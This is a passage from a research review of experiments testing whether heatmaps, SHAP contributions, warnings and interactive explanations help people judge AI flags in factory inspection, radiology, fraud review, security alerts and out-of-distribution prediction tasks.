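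Every worker saw a picture of a defect-free board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100. Workers were told in the instructions that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. Twenty-two workers had only this information, and the other 26 also saw a heatmap.

The system is an anomaly detector that Senoner and colleagues trained on 200 other pictures, all of faultless boards. It compares a new picture with a training picture using the structural similarity index, a standard measure that runs from 0 (nothing alike) to 1 (identical). The quality score is this similarity on a scale of 0 to 100. The heatmap shows how much each pixel differs from the training pictures, with blue for a small difference and yellow to red for a large one.

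A score below 90 is therefore a flag in this report's sense, and the heatmap explains that flag rather than a prediction. A reviewer who rejects the board accepts the flag. This makes the experiment the closest match so far to the comparison missing from medicine. The main difference is that there is no second model whose answer the reviewer could keep. An unusual board is usually defective, so in the factory, checking whether a board is really unusual is almost the same as checking whether something is wrong with it.

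| Circuit boards | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faultless boards that a worker approves and the share of defective boards that the worker rejects. Someone who approved all 200 boards would have a plain accuracy of 86 percent but a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. The gain of 7.7 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0. The detector alone reached 95.6 percent, and 19 of the 26 workers with heatmaps did better.

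The figures for wrong predictions come from only five boards, three faultless ones that the detector flagged and two defective ones that it missed. Workers without heatmaps accepted a wrong prediction in 15 of 110 decisions, and workers with heatmaps did so in 4 of 130. Most of the reduction in the number of errors came from the other 195 boards, where the detector was right. The average worker wrongly overruled it on about 13 of these boards without heatmaps and about 3 with them.

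Senoner and colleagues don't report right flags and false alarms separately, but their figures set limits for both. Workers with heatmaps made four mistakes on wrong predictions in total, so they accepted at most 4 of their 78 false alarms and overrode at least 95 percent. Workers without heatmaps overrode at least 77 percent. The defect counts imply that heatmaps raised acceptance of right flags from 81–83 percent to about 93 percent. Accuracy on false alarms probably rose too, and at worst fell by five points. This is the pattern to expect if heatmaps help people verify flags and don't just persuade them to accept flags.

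A likely reason is that the heatmap shows workers where to look. A worker who sees only a score of 84 has a few seconds to search a whole board of small components, and may find nothing wrong and approve it. With a heatmap, the worker can go straight to the coloured spot and compare it with the same spot on the faultless board. The picture of the faultless board probably matters a lot. Both groups had it, so the experiment shows only what a heatmap adds to a normal example. The doctors in the pneumonia study had no use for typical X-rays, but X-rays vary even between healthy patients, while two boards of the same type should look identical.

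Defects were also more common in the experiment than in the workers' normal job, as Senoner and colleagues point out, and 26 of the 29 flags were right. If one board in 200 were defective and the detector performed equally well, 10,000 boards would produce about 46 right flags and 174 false alarms. The workers' ability to dismiss false alarms would then matter far more, but the evidence for it comes from the three boards that were wrongly flagged in the experiment.

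### Better accuracy with fewer errors caught

In early 2024, the same group repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States. Each judged whether 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, and seven of the X-rays did. Sixty-one radiologists saw only a score, and 52 also saw a heatmap.

This system is a neural network, not an anomaly detector, and it learned to recognise lesions and nine other findings from about 224,000 labelled X-rays. Its heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, a method for marking the regions that most influenced the network's answer, so they explain the prediction.

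| Chest X-rays | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays with lesions recognised | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The radiologists became more accurate while catching fewer of the system's errors because the system was right on 45 of the X-rays and wrong on five. They followed its right predictions 9.7 percentage points more often, which added 0.097 × 45 ≈ 4.4 correct answers per radiologist. They overruled its wrong predictions 6.9 points less often, which removed 0.069 × 5 ≈ 0.3. The net gain was about four X-rays out of 50.

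All of that gain came from healthy X-rays, since the share of lesions that the radiologists recognised didn't change. The figures imply that without heatmaps they suspected a lesion in about 14 of the 43 healthy X-rays, while the system reported lesions in only three. Anything that made the radiologists agree with the system more often would have made them more accurate, whether or not it helped them check its answers.

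Comparing how often people followed right and wrong predictions is more informative. Without heatmaps, the radiologists followed 72 percent of the right predictions and 42 percent of the wrong ones, a gap of 30 points. With heatmaps, they followed more of both and the gap was 33 points, so they were more willing to agree with the AI but hardly better at telling when it was right. The factory workers' gap grew from 80 to more than 95 points.

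This would matter for flagged X-rays, where wrong answers should be more common. If radiologists responded to them as they did here, and q is again the share of wrong answers among those a person checks, adding the heatmap would lower their accuracy when

6.9q > 9.7(1 − q), or q > 0.58

In Shin and colleagues' study, about 88 percent of the program's reports of enlarged hearts in children were wrong. A heatmap that made radiologists more willing to accept those reports would do harm.

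The drop from 57.7 to 50.8 percent may be due to chance. Senoner and colleagues report no test for it, and the drop is only about 1.6 standard errors if we treat all 565 decisions on wrong predictions as independent. Those decisions also all concern the same five X-rays. The safer conclusion is that the heatmaps didn't help radiologists catch the system's errors.

### What a look at the marked spot can settle

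The two experiments' results fit the idea that a heatmap helps when the cause is local and a person can check it by eye. Circuit board defects and lung lesions are both local, but the board defects are easier to check. A worker can compare the marked spot with a faultless board and see that a component is missing. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that may or may not be a lesion, and has no healthy image of the same chest to compare it with.

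Two other results support this reading. Even without heatmaps, the workers overruled 86 percent of the wrong predictions and the radiologists only 58 percent, so the boards were easier to check. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the board task with members of the public, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the workers, so comparing a marked spot with a reference picture seems to take little training. Still, the board and X-ray experiments also differed in the type of system, the type of heatmap and the setting, and any of these could have contributed to the difference in results.

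Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI answers that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can trace the path to check. Among 29 results from earlier experiments, they find only five in which the explanation helped people using an AI outperform both the AI alone and people alone. The explanations in all five allowed such a check. Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, so the list illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

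They also point out that checking an explanation may confirm the AI's answer but be unable to refute it. If the drawn path runs through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. Similarly, an intact component under a red spot shows that the heatmap marked the wrong place, but the board may still have a defect somewhere else.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested this situation with a simulated chocolate factory. Thirty people looked for a small fault, such as a hair or an air bubble, in pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars. Before each picture, they read whether the AI had classified the chocolate as faulty. In half the experiment, a red box also marked the suspected fault. The researchers invented the AI's answers and placed the boxes by hand so they could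 control each type of mistake.

The boxes reduced the error rate from 14.3 to 8.7 percent and the average time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds. In one picture out of ten, however, the AI correctly judged the chocolate faulty, but the box marked an intact bar. People made more errors in those pictures with the box than without it. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often. Not everyone did this, and Müller and colleagues found large differences between individuals.

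These faults were local and visible, so the condition must also require the mark to be in the right place. A reviewer who checks a misplaced mark and finds nothing there may override a correct flag. This might explain some of the cases in which workers at Siemens approved a defective board despite a correct flag and a heatmap. An inspection tool in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) could reduce the problem, because inspectors accept, reject or adjust each marked region and then confirm the decision about the whole image separately.

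When reviewers can't tell at a glance whether the AI is right, it may help to tell them what to look for. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tracked the gaze of 56 people with clinical training as they judged 24 chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong on six. Half of the participants could open a card, with no heatmap, that named a region to check and the signs of fluid there, such as a blunted angle at the edge of the lung. When the advice was wrong, these participants looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often and looked at the X-ray for longer. The main results are about where people looked, so they show more checking but not necessarily better decisions.

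### Naming the defect

A heatmap marks a spot, but the reviewer must work out what is wrong there. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) presents ConVAD, a detector for industrial products that also explains its verdicts in words. ConVAD scores a picture for a list of concepts, such as "hole" or "visible ink", then computes its verdict from those scores. Each concept j contributes its score c_j times a learned weight w_j. The display lists the concepts that contributed most, next to a heatmap.

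Unlike the Siemens detector, ConVAD must be trained on examples of defects, either real or computer-generated. A second part of the network learns only from normal products and can catch defects that the concepts don't cover, but the concepts determined the result in about nine cases in ten. The words therefore suit familiar kinds of defect better than entirely new ones.

Stropeni and colleagues compared ConVAD with AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV, two systems that use language models to describe defects. Thirty-two graduate students and researchers gave 582 responses. For each picture, they saw a system's verdict and explanation and answered two questions: whether the verdict seemed correct and whether the explanation was helpful. The group combined the answers into three categories:

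- An explanation is effective if the participant found it at least partly helpful and judged the verdict correctly.
- It is misleading if the participant found it at least partly helpful but judged the verdict incorrectly.
- It is useless if the participant found it unhelpful or was unsure about the verdict.

| | Effective | Misleading | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyGPT | 33.2% | 18.4% | 48.4% |
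| Anomaly-OV | 60.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
| ConVAD | 73.5% | 3.1% | 23.5% |

This measure is better than a plain rating of helpfulness because it compares the participant's judgement with the truth. Participants rated Anomaly-OV at least partly helpful in 81.7 percent of responses and ConVAD in 84.2 percent, a difference that was not significant. The two systems differed much more clearly in their share of misleading explanations.

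But the measure can't show that an explanation caused a correct judgement, because nobody judged the verdicts without an explanation. If a participant spots a large crack unaided and then calls the explanation helpful, that counts as a success for the explanation.

The measure also depends on how often each system is right. If someone believed every verdict without checking and found every explanation helpful, a system that was right 97 percent of the time would have 97 percent effective explanations and 3 percent misleading ones. For a system that was right 88 percent of the time, the figures would be 88 and 12 percent. Each system in the study kept its natural mix of right and wrong verdicts, so ConVAD's low misleading share could partly reflect fewer wrong verdicts. A more useful measure would be how often people believed a wrong verdict when they saw one, but ConVAD's 3.1 percent amounts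 to about six responses, too few to say much about that.

The third category has a different problem, since it counts uncertainty as a failure. A reviewer who finds an explanation helpful but is still unsure may ask for a second opinion, which is often the right response to a flag.

The systems also mostly had different pictures, and Anomaly-OV produced no heatmaps. AnomalyGPT produced them but had the worst results, so a heatmap doesn't guarantee that people find an explanation useful. Favourable ratings also don't guarantee better decisions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) found that ratings of understanding and trust rose when they added AI-written text to heatmaps and similar displays, but they didn't measure decisions.

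Naming works less well when a defect is spread out. Stropeni and colleagues used an AI model to label the concepts in each training picture, and checked its labels for pictures of hazelnuts by hand. When the model assigned a concept typical of normal nuts, it was right 99 percent of the time on average, compared with 71 percent for concepts typical of defects. They attribute the unreliable labels mainly to diffuse features such as "uneven tone", which even an expert may judge arbitrarily.

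### When the whole image is unusual

Senoner and colleagues mention dust and changed lighting as possible causes of wrong predictions. Dust is local and visible, so a worker who sees a speck under the red spot can dismiss the flag. Changed lighting affects the whole picture, so there is no particular spot to check.

An invented example shows why the score alone can't distinguish the two kinds of cause. Suppose a detector divides a picture of a board into 100 equal patches and averages their similarity to a faultless board, which is normally 0.98. A missing component lowers 12 patches to 0.20, and a dimmer lamp lowers all 100 to 0.89. On a scale of 0 to 100, the scores are

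missing component: 88 × 0.98 + 12 × 0.20 ≈ 89

dimmer lamp: 100 × 0.89 = 89

Both scores are below 90, so the detector flags both boards. For the missing component, the 12 patches account for the whole drop and the heatmap has one clear spot. For the dimmer lamp, each patch accounts for one percent of the drop, so an accurate heatmap would have the same faint colour everywhere. Many programs stretch the colours so that the largest value in each picture is always red. Small random differences between patches could then produce a red spot on a good component.

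In the factory, this mistake might do no harm. The worker checks the component, finds nothing wrong and correctly approves the board, though for the wrong reason. When a hospital image comes from an unfamiliar scanner, the same reasoning can lead to the wrong decision. The radiologist sees healthy tissue in the marked patch of lung and overrides the flag. But the scanner's processing may have changed the whole image in a way that makes the model unreliable, and healthy tissue in one patch is no evidence against that.

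A display could avoid this by measuring how concentrated the deviation is before it shows a heatmap. In the example, the 12 most unusual patches account for 100 percent of the drop for the missing component and 12 percent for the lamp. When the share is low, a short message naming the scanner and explaining that the whole image differs from the training data would be more accurate than a red spot. The message could also give the model's error rate on images from that scanner, if the hospital knows it. Neither the Siemens experiment nor the ConVAD study tested such a message.

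## Feature contributions: income, fraud and apartment prices

A payment or a census record has fields instead of pixels, so an explanation usually lists how much each field raised or lowered the score, rather than showing a heatmap. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a widely used method for calculating these contributions.

### A share of the score for each field

A model of apartment prices in New York City makes the method easy to follow. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, gave some of their participants this formula:

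price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model predicts $1,516,000 for an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. SHAP compares this with $1,062,000, the average prediction for the ten apartments that participants practised on, and divides the $454,000 difference among the fields.

| Field | This apartment | Average | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
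| Bathrooms | 3 | 1.2 | +$630,000 |
| Square feet | 726 | 902 | −$176,000 |
| Bedrooms | 1 | 1.4 | $0 |

Each share is the field's weight in the formula times the difference between the field's value and its average. Most models don't just add up their fields, so a field's effect depends on which other fields are already known. Suppose a fraud model gives the average payment a score of 10. A new card alone raises the score to 20, a foreign delivery address alone also raises it to 20, and both together raise it to 70. The card adds 10 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second. SHAP averages over all orders, so the card and the address each get 30 points, which bring the average score of 10 up to 70.

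The apartment is strange because it has three bathrooms but only one bedroom. The model ignores bedrooms, so it overprices the apartment and SHAP gives bedrooms a share of zero. SHAP's list correctly explains the prediction, but it doesn't show the combination that a reviewer needs to notice. SHAP can also divide a detector's score among the fields, and bedrooms could get a large share if the detector used both bedrooms and bathrooms. The experiments with people described below used SHAP only to explain predictions.

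### True and false alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP helps people tell true alerts from false ones. An alert here is a record that the model assigns to the target category. Dismissing an alert means rejecting the model's answer, which is not true of dismissing an out-of-distribution flag.

In the first experiment, 102 students on a machine-learning course judged alerts from a model that used five census fields to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw the fields, the model's confidence and its average confidence. Each student judged ten alerts twice, first without SHAP and then with it. Their accuracy was 59 percent without SHAP and 61 percent with it, and the difference was not significant.

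A result like this can simply mean that the experiment was too small. Weerts and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test with a limit of 5 percentage points, and it ruled out any larger difference. SHAP also made no meaningful difference to how much mental effort the students reported. Unlike the radiologists in the pneumonia study, who were usually right before they saw the model's answer, these students had a lot of room to improve, since random guessing would have been right half the time.

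However, the students saw the SHAP values only after they had answered once, and people may be slow to change an answer they have already given. The accuracy figure also combines true and false alerts, so a gain on one kind could hide a loss on the other.

Afterwards, the students discussed the cases in small groups and wrote 22 reports on how one could have told true alerts from false ones. They cited the model's confidence more than anything except the record itself, and often used SHAP to adjust it. One group noticed that a capital gain had lowered the predicted chance of a high income, which seemed backwards to them, so they thought the model's confidence was too low. Explanations changed a group's initial belief in only a few cases.

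Weerts and colleagues worry about this reliance on confidence because a model's raw confidence often doesn't match how often it is right. The problem could be worse for flagged inputs. The Lunit program, for example, gave a healthy infant a high score.

In the second experiment, the model used 13 fields to predict whether pupils at two Portuguese schools would pass mathematics. The 57 participants, mostly graduate students, saw one set of alerts with SHAP and a separate set without. Twenty other students had estimated beforehand how much each field should count, so Weerts and colleagues could check whether SHAP helped more when it agreed with human intuition. They found no significant effect of SHAP on accuracy or effort, whether or not it agreed with intuition.

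This null result is much weaker than the first. If people were right 60 percent of the time without SHAP, the confidence interval would allow for accuracy between about 42 and 80 percent with it.

The participants' written reasons show that they read the explanations. For one pupil, SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the number of absences. Eleven of the 29 people who saw this mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. Similar shifts appeared in five of the fourteen cases. A highlight on a flag would probably direct attention in the same way.

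### Fraud analysts at work

Students judging census records have no experience and nothing at stake. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional fraud analysts who review payments for an online retailer. A model scores each payment for risk. The system automatically approves payments with low scores and declines those with high scores, and the analysts decide on the rest. This resembles reviewing out-of-distribution flags because a person takes over where the model is least dependable, although a payment can be hard to classify without being unusual.

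The analysts first judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well. Finally, they judged 300 with each of three kinds of explanation, SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). Each explanation listed the six fields that had contributed most, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. Half of the payments were fraudulent.

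| 2021 experiment | Accuracy | Fraud declined | Legitimate payments declined | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 25.6–31.1% | 10.1–12.7% | 43.0–50.3 s |

The score made the analysts about 15 seconds faster, but their accuracy fell from 62 to 51 percent, which is about chance. That drop is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.08. Adding explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

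These figures imply that the analysts approved at least about three quarters of the payments, although half were fraudulent. They probably expected fraud to be much rarer, as it is in their real job. A test of flags could go wrong in the same way if it showed reviewers far more correct flags than they normally see.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, ran the experiment again with the same three analysts and the same retailer. They thought that the first set-up had departed too far from the analysts' real work, so they made these changes:

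- They restored the real fraud rate among reviewed payments, which was 15 percent.
- They let the analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can in their normal work.
- They raised the number of payments to 500 for each version of the display.
- They added two sham explanations. One listed random fields, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an IP address.
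- They made lost revenue the main measure of success instead of accuracy.

The last change matters because the two kinds of error don't cost the same. After talking to the analysts, the group assumed that approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value. Declining a legitimate customer has a 50 percent chance of losing the sale and a 10 percent chance of losing later purchases, which they assumed to be worth three times as much. The expected cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the value of the payment. They add up these costs and divide by everything the legitimate customers could have brought in:

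lost revenue = (0.8 × legitimate value declined + 3 × fraudulent value approved) / (4 × all legitimate value)

Approving every payment would be right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were with any version of the display. But if all payments had the same value, it would lose 3 × 0.15 / (4 × 0.85) ≈ 13 percent of the possible revenue, more than the analysts lost with any version.

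| 2022 experiment | Lost revenue | Accuracy | Fraud declined | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter | 9.7–11.6% | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 57.7–67.3 s |
| With random fields | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 s |

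This time, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, although it didn't significantly reduce the lost revenue. The explanations then slowed them down by 6 to 16 seconds per payment and didn't significantly improve any measure of their decisions. The sham explanations did about as well as the real ones.

The analysts declined a smaller share of the fraud with the real explanations, by about ten percentage points, or about eight of the roughly 75 fraudulent payments in each version. The difference was not significant. The content of the explanations probably didn't cause the drop, because it was the same with random fields. The analysts saw the versions in a fixed order and approved more payments towards the end, so they may simply have become more lenient.

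It is harder to explain why the score reduced accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022. The different fraud rates don't account for this arithmetically. If we apply the 2021 error rates to a sample with 15 percent fraud, accuracy still falls, from about 77 percent with the data alone to about 72 percent with the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic mix may have impaired the analysts' judgement. The difference could also be due to chance, given the smaller samples and the p-value of 0.08.

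In both experiments, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the score alone. With only three analysts, the results can't show how other people would respond, but these three were the retailer's entire staff for the job. The main limit for this report is that SHAP and the other methods explained a fraud score rather than an out-of-distribution flag. They rearranged information the analysts already had on the screen, whereas an explanation of a flag can add new information, such as that the training data include hardly any payments from a certain country.

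Sham explanations are worth including in a test of flags, because they help separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any extra panel on the screen. The analysts said they were sure of their decision for 24 percent of payments with the score alone, and for 27 to 36 percent with real explanations. They rated the sham explanations much lower than the real ones, but their decisions were no better with the real ones.

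### What the analysts wanted

In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts said the explanations were useful for pointing to parts of the data. They also wanted to be able to check an explanation easily against the rest of the record, see whether the reason matched how they or their team usually decide, and know how accurate the same explanation had been for earlier payments. One asked for all the important points in a single window, to avoid scrolling.

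Most of these requests are for information that would help people check a flag. A list that shows "delivery address: +30" doesn't let an analyst check whether the address is a problem. A message such as "In 40 earlier payments with this reason, 6 were fraudulent" would be more useful. Similarly, if an X-ray was flagged because the patient is a child, it would help to show the model's error rate on children. However, the experiment didn't test whether meeting these requests would improve decisions.

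The analysts also dealt with the explanations differently. One stopped using them when they didn't make sense and became faster as a result. Another checked each one against the data, which takes time that a reviewer with a long queue may not have.

A related project suggests that highlights work better when they are designed for the decision people have to make. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment on matching documents, a stand-in for choosing reviewers for scientific papers. Highlights from standard explanation methods made people more confident but led to significantly worse decisions. Highlights designed for the task, which marked similar passages in the two documents, led to better decisions than no highlights.

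In one example, only a mention of rising river levels set the right article apart from the other candidates. The standard methods didn't mark it clearly, because they show what influenced a model, not what distinguishes the options. An equivalent explanation for a flag would highlight what separates a harmless oddity from one that makes the model fail. A detector's score doesn't contain that information, so a designer would have to get it from records of the model's past errors.

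### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Another approach is to show people the whole model instead of listing a few contributions. The apartment-price experiments tested this with 3,800 members of the public. In the first, 1,250 people estimated what apartments in one neighbourhood had sold for. Some saw the model's formula, others saw only its prediction, and another group had no model. The model used either two fields or eight.

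People with a model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than people without one, but less accurately than if they had copied its predictions. People who saw the two-field model's formula didn't follow that model significantly more closely than people who saw only the eight-field model's predictions followed theirs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then added two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model overprices.

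The researchers had made up the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price for it than people who didn't. The other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, so the researchers could compare the estimates with its actual price. People with no model estimated the price most accurately, followed by people who saw only the prediction, and then people who saw the formula. A second experiment with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the country, had similar results.

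This is surprising because the formula makes the mistake easy to find. It adds $350,000 per bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they knew there would be a model, and the harm from seeing the formula disappeared. They may have noticed the odd layout while they had nothing else to look at.

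The fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people, who all used the two-field model; half of them saw its formula. They were shown two made-up apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms, one of 726 square feet and the other of only 350. Half the participants also saw a red message above these apartments about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account.

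People who saw the message moved further away from the model's inflated prices for both apartments. The test statistics imply a modest effect, about a third of a standard deviation, that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among people who didn't see the message, seeing the formula again made them worse at correcting the model, but it made no significant difference among those who did.

The message was similar to a flag with a highlighted feature, because it warned that the input was unusual and named the fields responsible. These included the number of bedrooms, which SHAP would have given a contribution of zero. People who have lived in an apartment can also judge how much a third bathroom adds to the price of a one-bedroom home, so the participants could use the reason to improve their estimates.

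Every warning included both a reason and advice on what to do, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the reason. A plain warning might have worked nearly as well, as it did in DiSorbo and colleagues' experiment on numerical predictions.

More seriously, the message was never a false alarm. It appeared only on apartments that the model overpriced, so any move away from the model's price counted as an improvement. Testing whether the message helped people *check* the model would have required unusual apartments that the model priced correctly. An ordinary apartment shown between the two unusual ones had no message, so it doesn't test this.

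The researchers also wrote the message by hand. They suggest that a second model could detect such cases in practice, but that model would be an out-of-distribution detector with its own misses and false alarms.

### Alerts in security operations

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, deal with false alarms all day. Many of their detectors learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alert when something differs from it, so their alerts can be very similar to out-of-distribution flags. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published a lot about explaining these alerts, but only a few measured people's decisions.

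*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that suggests which information to look at for each alert, such as packet counts or the content of the traffic. It also uses SHAP to show evidence for and against each type of attack, but makes no recommendation. Thirteen people with no experience as security analysts were right 65.4 percent of the time without the assistant and 86.5 percent with it, and they took 24 percent less time with it. On false positives, they were never right without the assistant and were right 53.8 percent of the time with it.

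This is one of the few results in which an aid clearly helped people dismiss false alarms, but the sample is tiny. The percentages are consistent with each person seeing four alerts per condition, one of them a false positive. If so, 53.8 percent means that seven of 13 people judged the false positive correctly. The assistant also selected relevant information in addition to using SHAP, and the selection may explain most of the improvement. A second version, in which people and the assistant took turns suggesting information, brought no improvement.

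*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation for an AI's recommendations. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of text | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
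| Counterfactual ("what would change the result") | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with text on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

People were most accurate with the style that hid the details until they asked for them, which fits the apartment-price evidence that too much information can distract. But every participant had an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four styles is better than no explanation. Rajhans, who works for a security company, also doesn't report accuracy separately for real threats and false alarms. The novices tended to over-trust the written text, which could have raised their accuracy if most of the recommendations were right.

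To separate useful reliance from blind agreement, researchers need to record what people decide before they see the advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this for alerts about attacks on drones, logging operators' decisions before and after the explanation to look for cases where they abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a similarly controlled study with 40 people, but its results so far come from simulations.

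Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, interviewed 15 practitioners about what makes a good report on an alert. Their criteria include a clear conclusion, concrete next steps and local background, such as what the affected machine is for. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes research inside a security centre, where analysts repeatedly collected evidence from separate systems. The researchers built an assistant that gathers this evidence and drafts a report, but leaves the decision to the analyst. Both studies are consistent with the fraud analysts' wish for information they can check in one place, but neither shows that having it in one place leads to better decisions.

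Technical tests of explanations leave the same question open. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) reports that a small, targeted change to the setup of a comparison can erase or reverse the apparent effect of a model's internal features on its alerts. This is a reason to doubt some explanations, but the study involved no analysts.

*PROVEX*, a tool by Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025), explains why a detector called KAIROS found something unusual. KAIROS learns to predict the next event on a computer, such as one program starting another or reading a file. It counts events that it predicts badly as anomalies and raises an alert when enough of them build up. PROVEX then marks the events that contributed most. In a recorded attack, the most important was a web server starting a command shell, which web servers rarely do. Removing this event lowered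 the anomaly score by 78 percent and made the alert disappear, so PROVEX had correctly identified what the detector responded to.

Dhanuka and Rastogi expect such explanations to improve analysts' trust and speed, but they didn't measure either. They also found that some alerts came from rare but harmless events, such as unusual activity by a maintenance program. PROVEX correctly identified these events as the cause of the alerts, which would help an analyst who recognised the maintenance work but could mislead one who didn't.

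## Written and interactive explanations when the data have shifted

Most of the experiments so far used inputs similar to the model's training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, gave people both in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) cases and compared fixed explanations with interactive ones.

### Young defendants and short biographies

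In two of the three tasks, participants used criminal defendants' records to make a prediction. In one, they predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and in the other, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third task, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession, such as surgeon or teacher, from a list of five.

To create OOD cases, Liu and colleagues trained each model on only part of the data. The pretrial model learned from defendants aged 25 or over and the reoffending model from those aged 26 or over, so younger defendants were out of distribution. The biography model learned from texts of at least 281 characters, and shorter ones were out of distribution. Each task had 1,296 online participants in six groups of 216, and each person judged ten familiar and ten OOD cases. One group had no help from the AI. Its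 accuracy, next to that of the AI alone, was:

| | Familiar: people | Familiar: AI | OOD: people | OOD: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, all the groups, with or without the AI's help, did worse than the AI alone. The gap was smaller on OOD cases, but no group did significantly better than the AI.

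These figures matter because accepting a flag means replacing the AI's answer with a person's. If a detector had flagged every short biography, every flag would have correctly identified an unusual input, but a reviewer who accepted them all would have been right 68.4 percent of the time instead of 76.6 percent. For the young defendants, accepting every flag would have changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction. So an explanation would be useful here only if it helped people work out which of the unusual cases the AI had got wrong.

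In the pretrial task, participants agreed with the AI's wrong answers less often for young defendants than for older ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at spotting the AI's mistakes on OOD cases. However, the guesses of people who never saw the AI's answers also matched its wrong answers less often for young defendants, so the drop doesn't have to come from checking the AI's answers.

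With the biographies, people tended to agree with the AI slightly *more* on OOD cases, perhaps because the short texts left them unsure. Chiang and Yin also found, in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), that people relied on an AI more for OOD cases.

### Sliders and deleted words

The fixed explanation highlighted the features or words that counted for and against the AI's answer. The interactive one also listed each feature's weight and let people change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, to see whether the answer changed.

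Interactivity made no significant difference to accuracy, or to how often people agreed with the AI's wrong answers, on either familiar or OOD cases. But in both defendant tasks, people found the AI's help more useful when they could interact with it. They also took longer, with a median of 12 minutes in the interactive groups and 7 in the others.

A pilot study with 15 people suggests one reason. Some participants hardly touched the controls, while others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do". The medical students who had a heartbeat editor had much the same problem.

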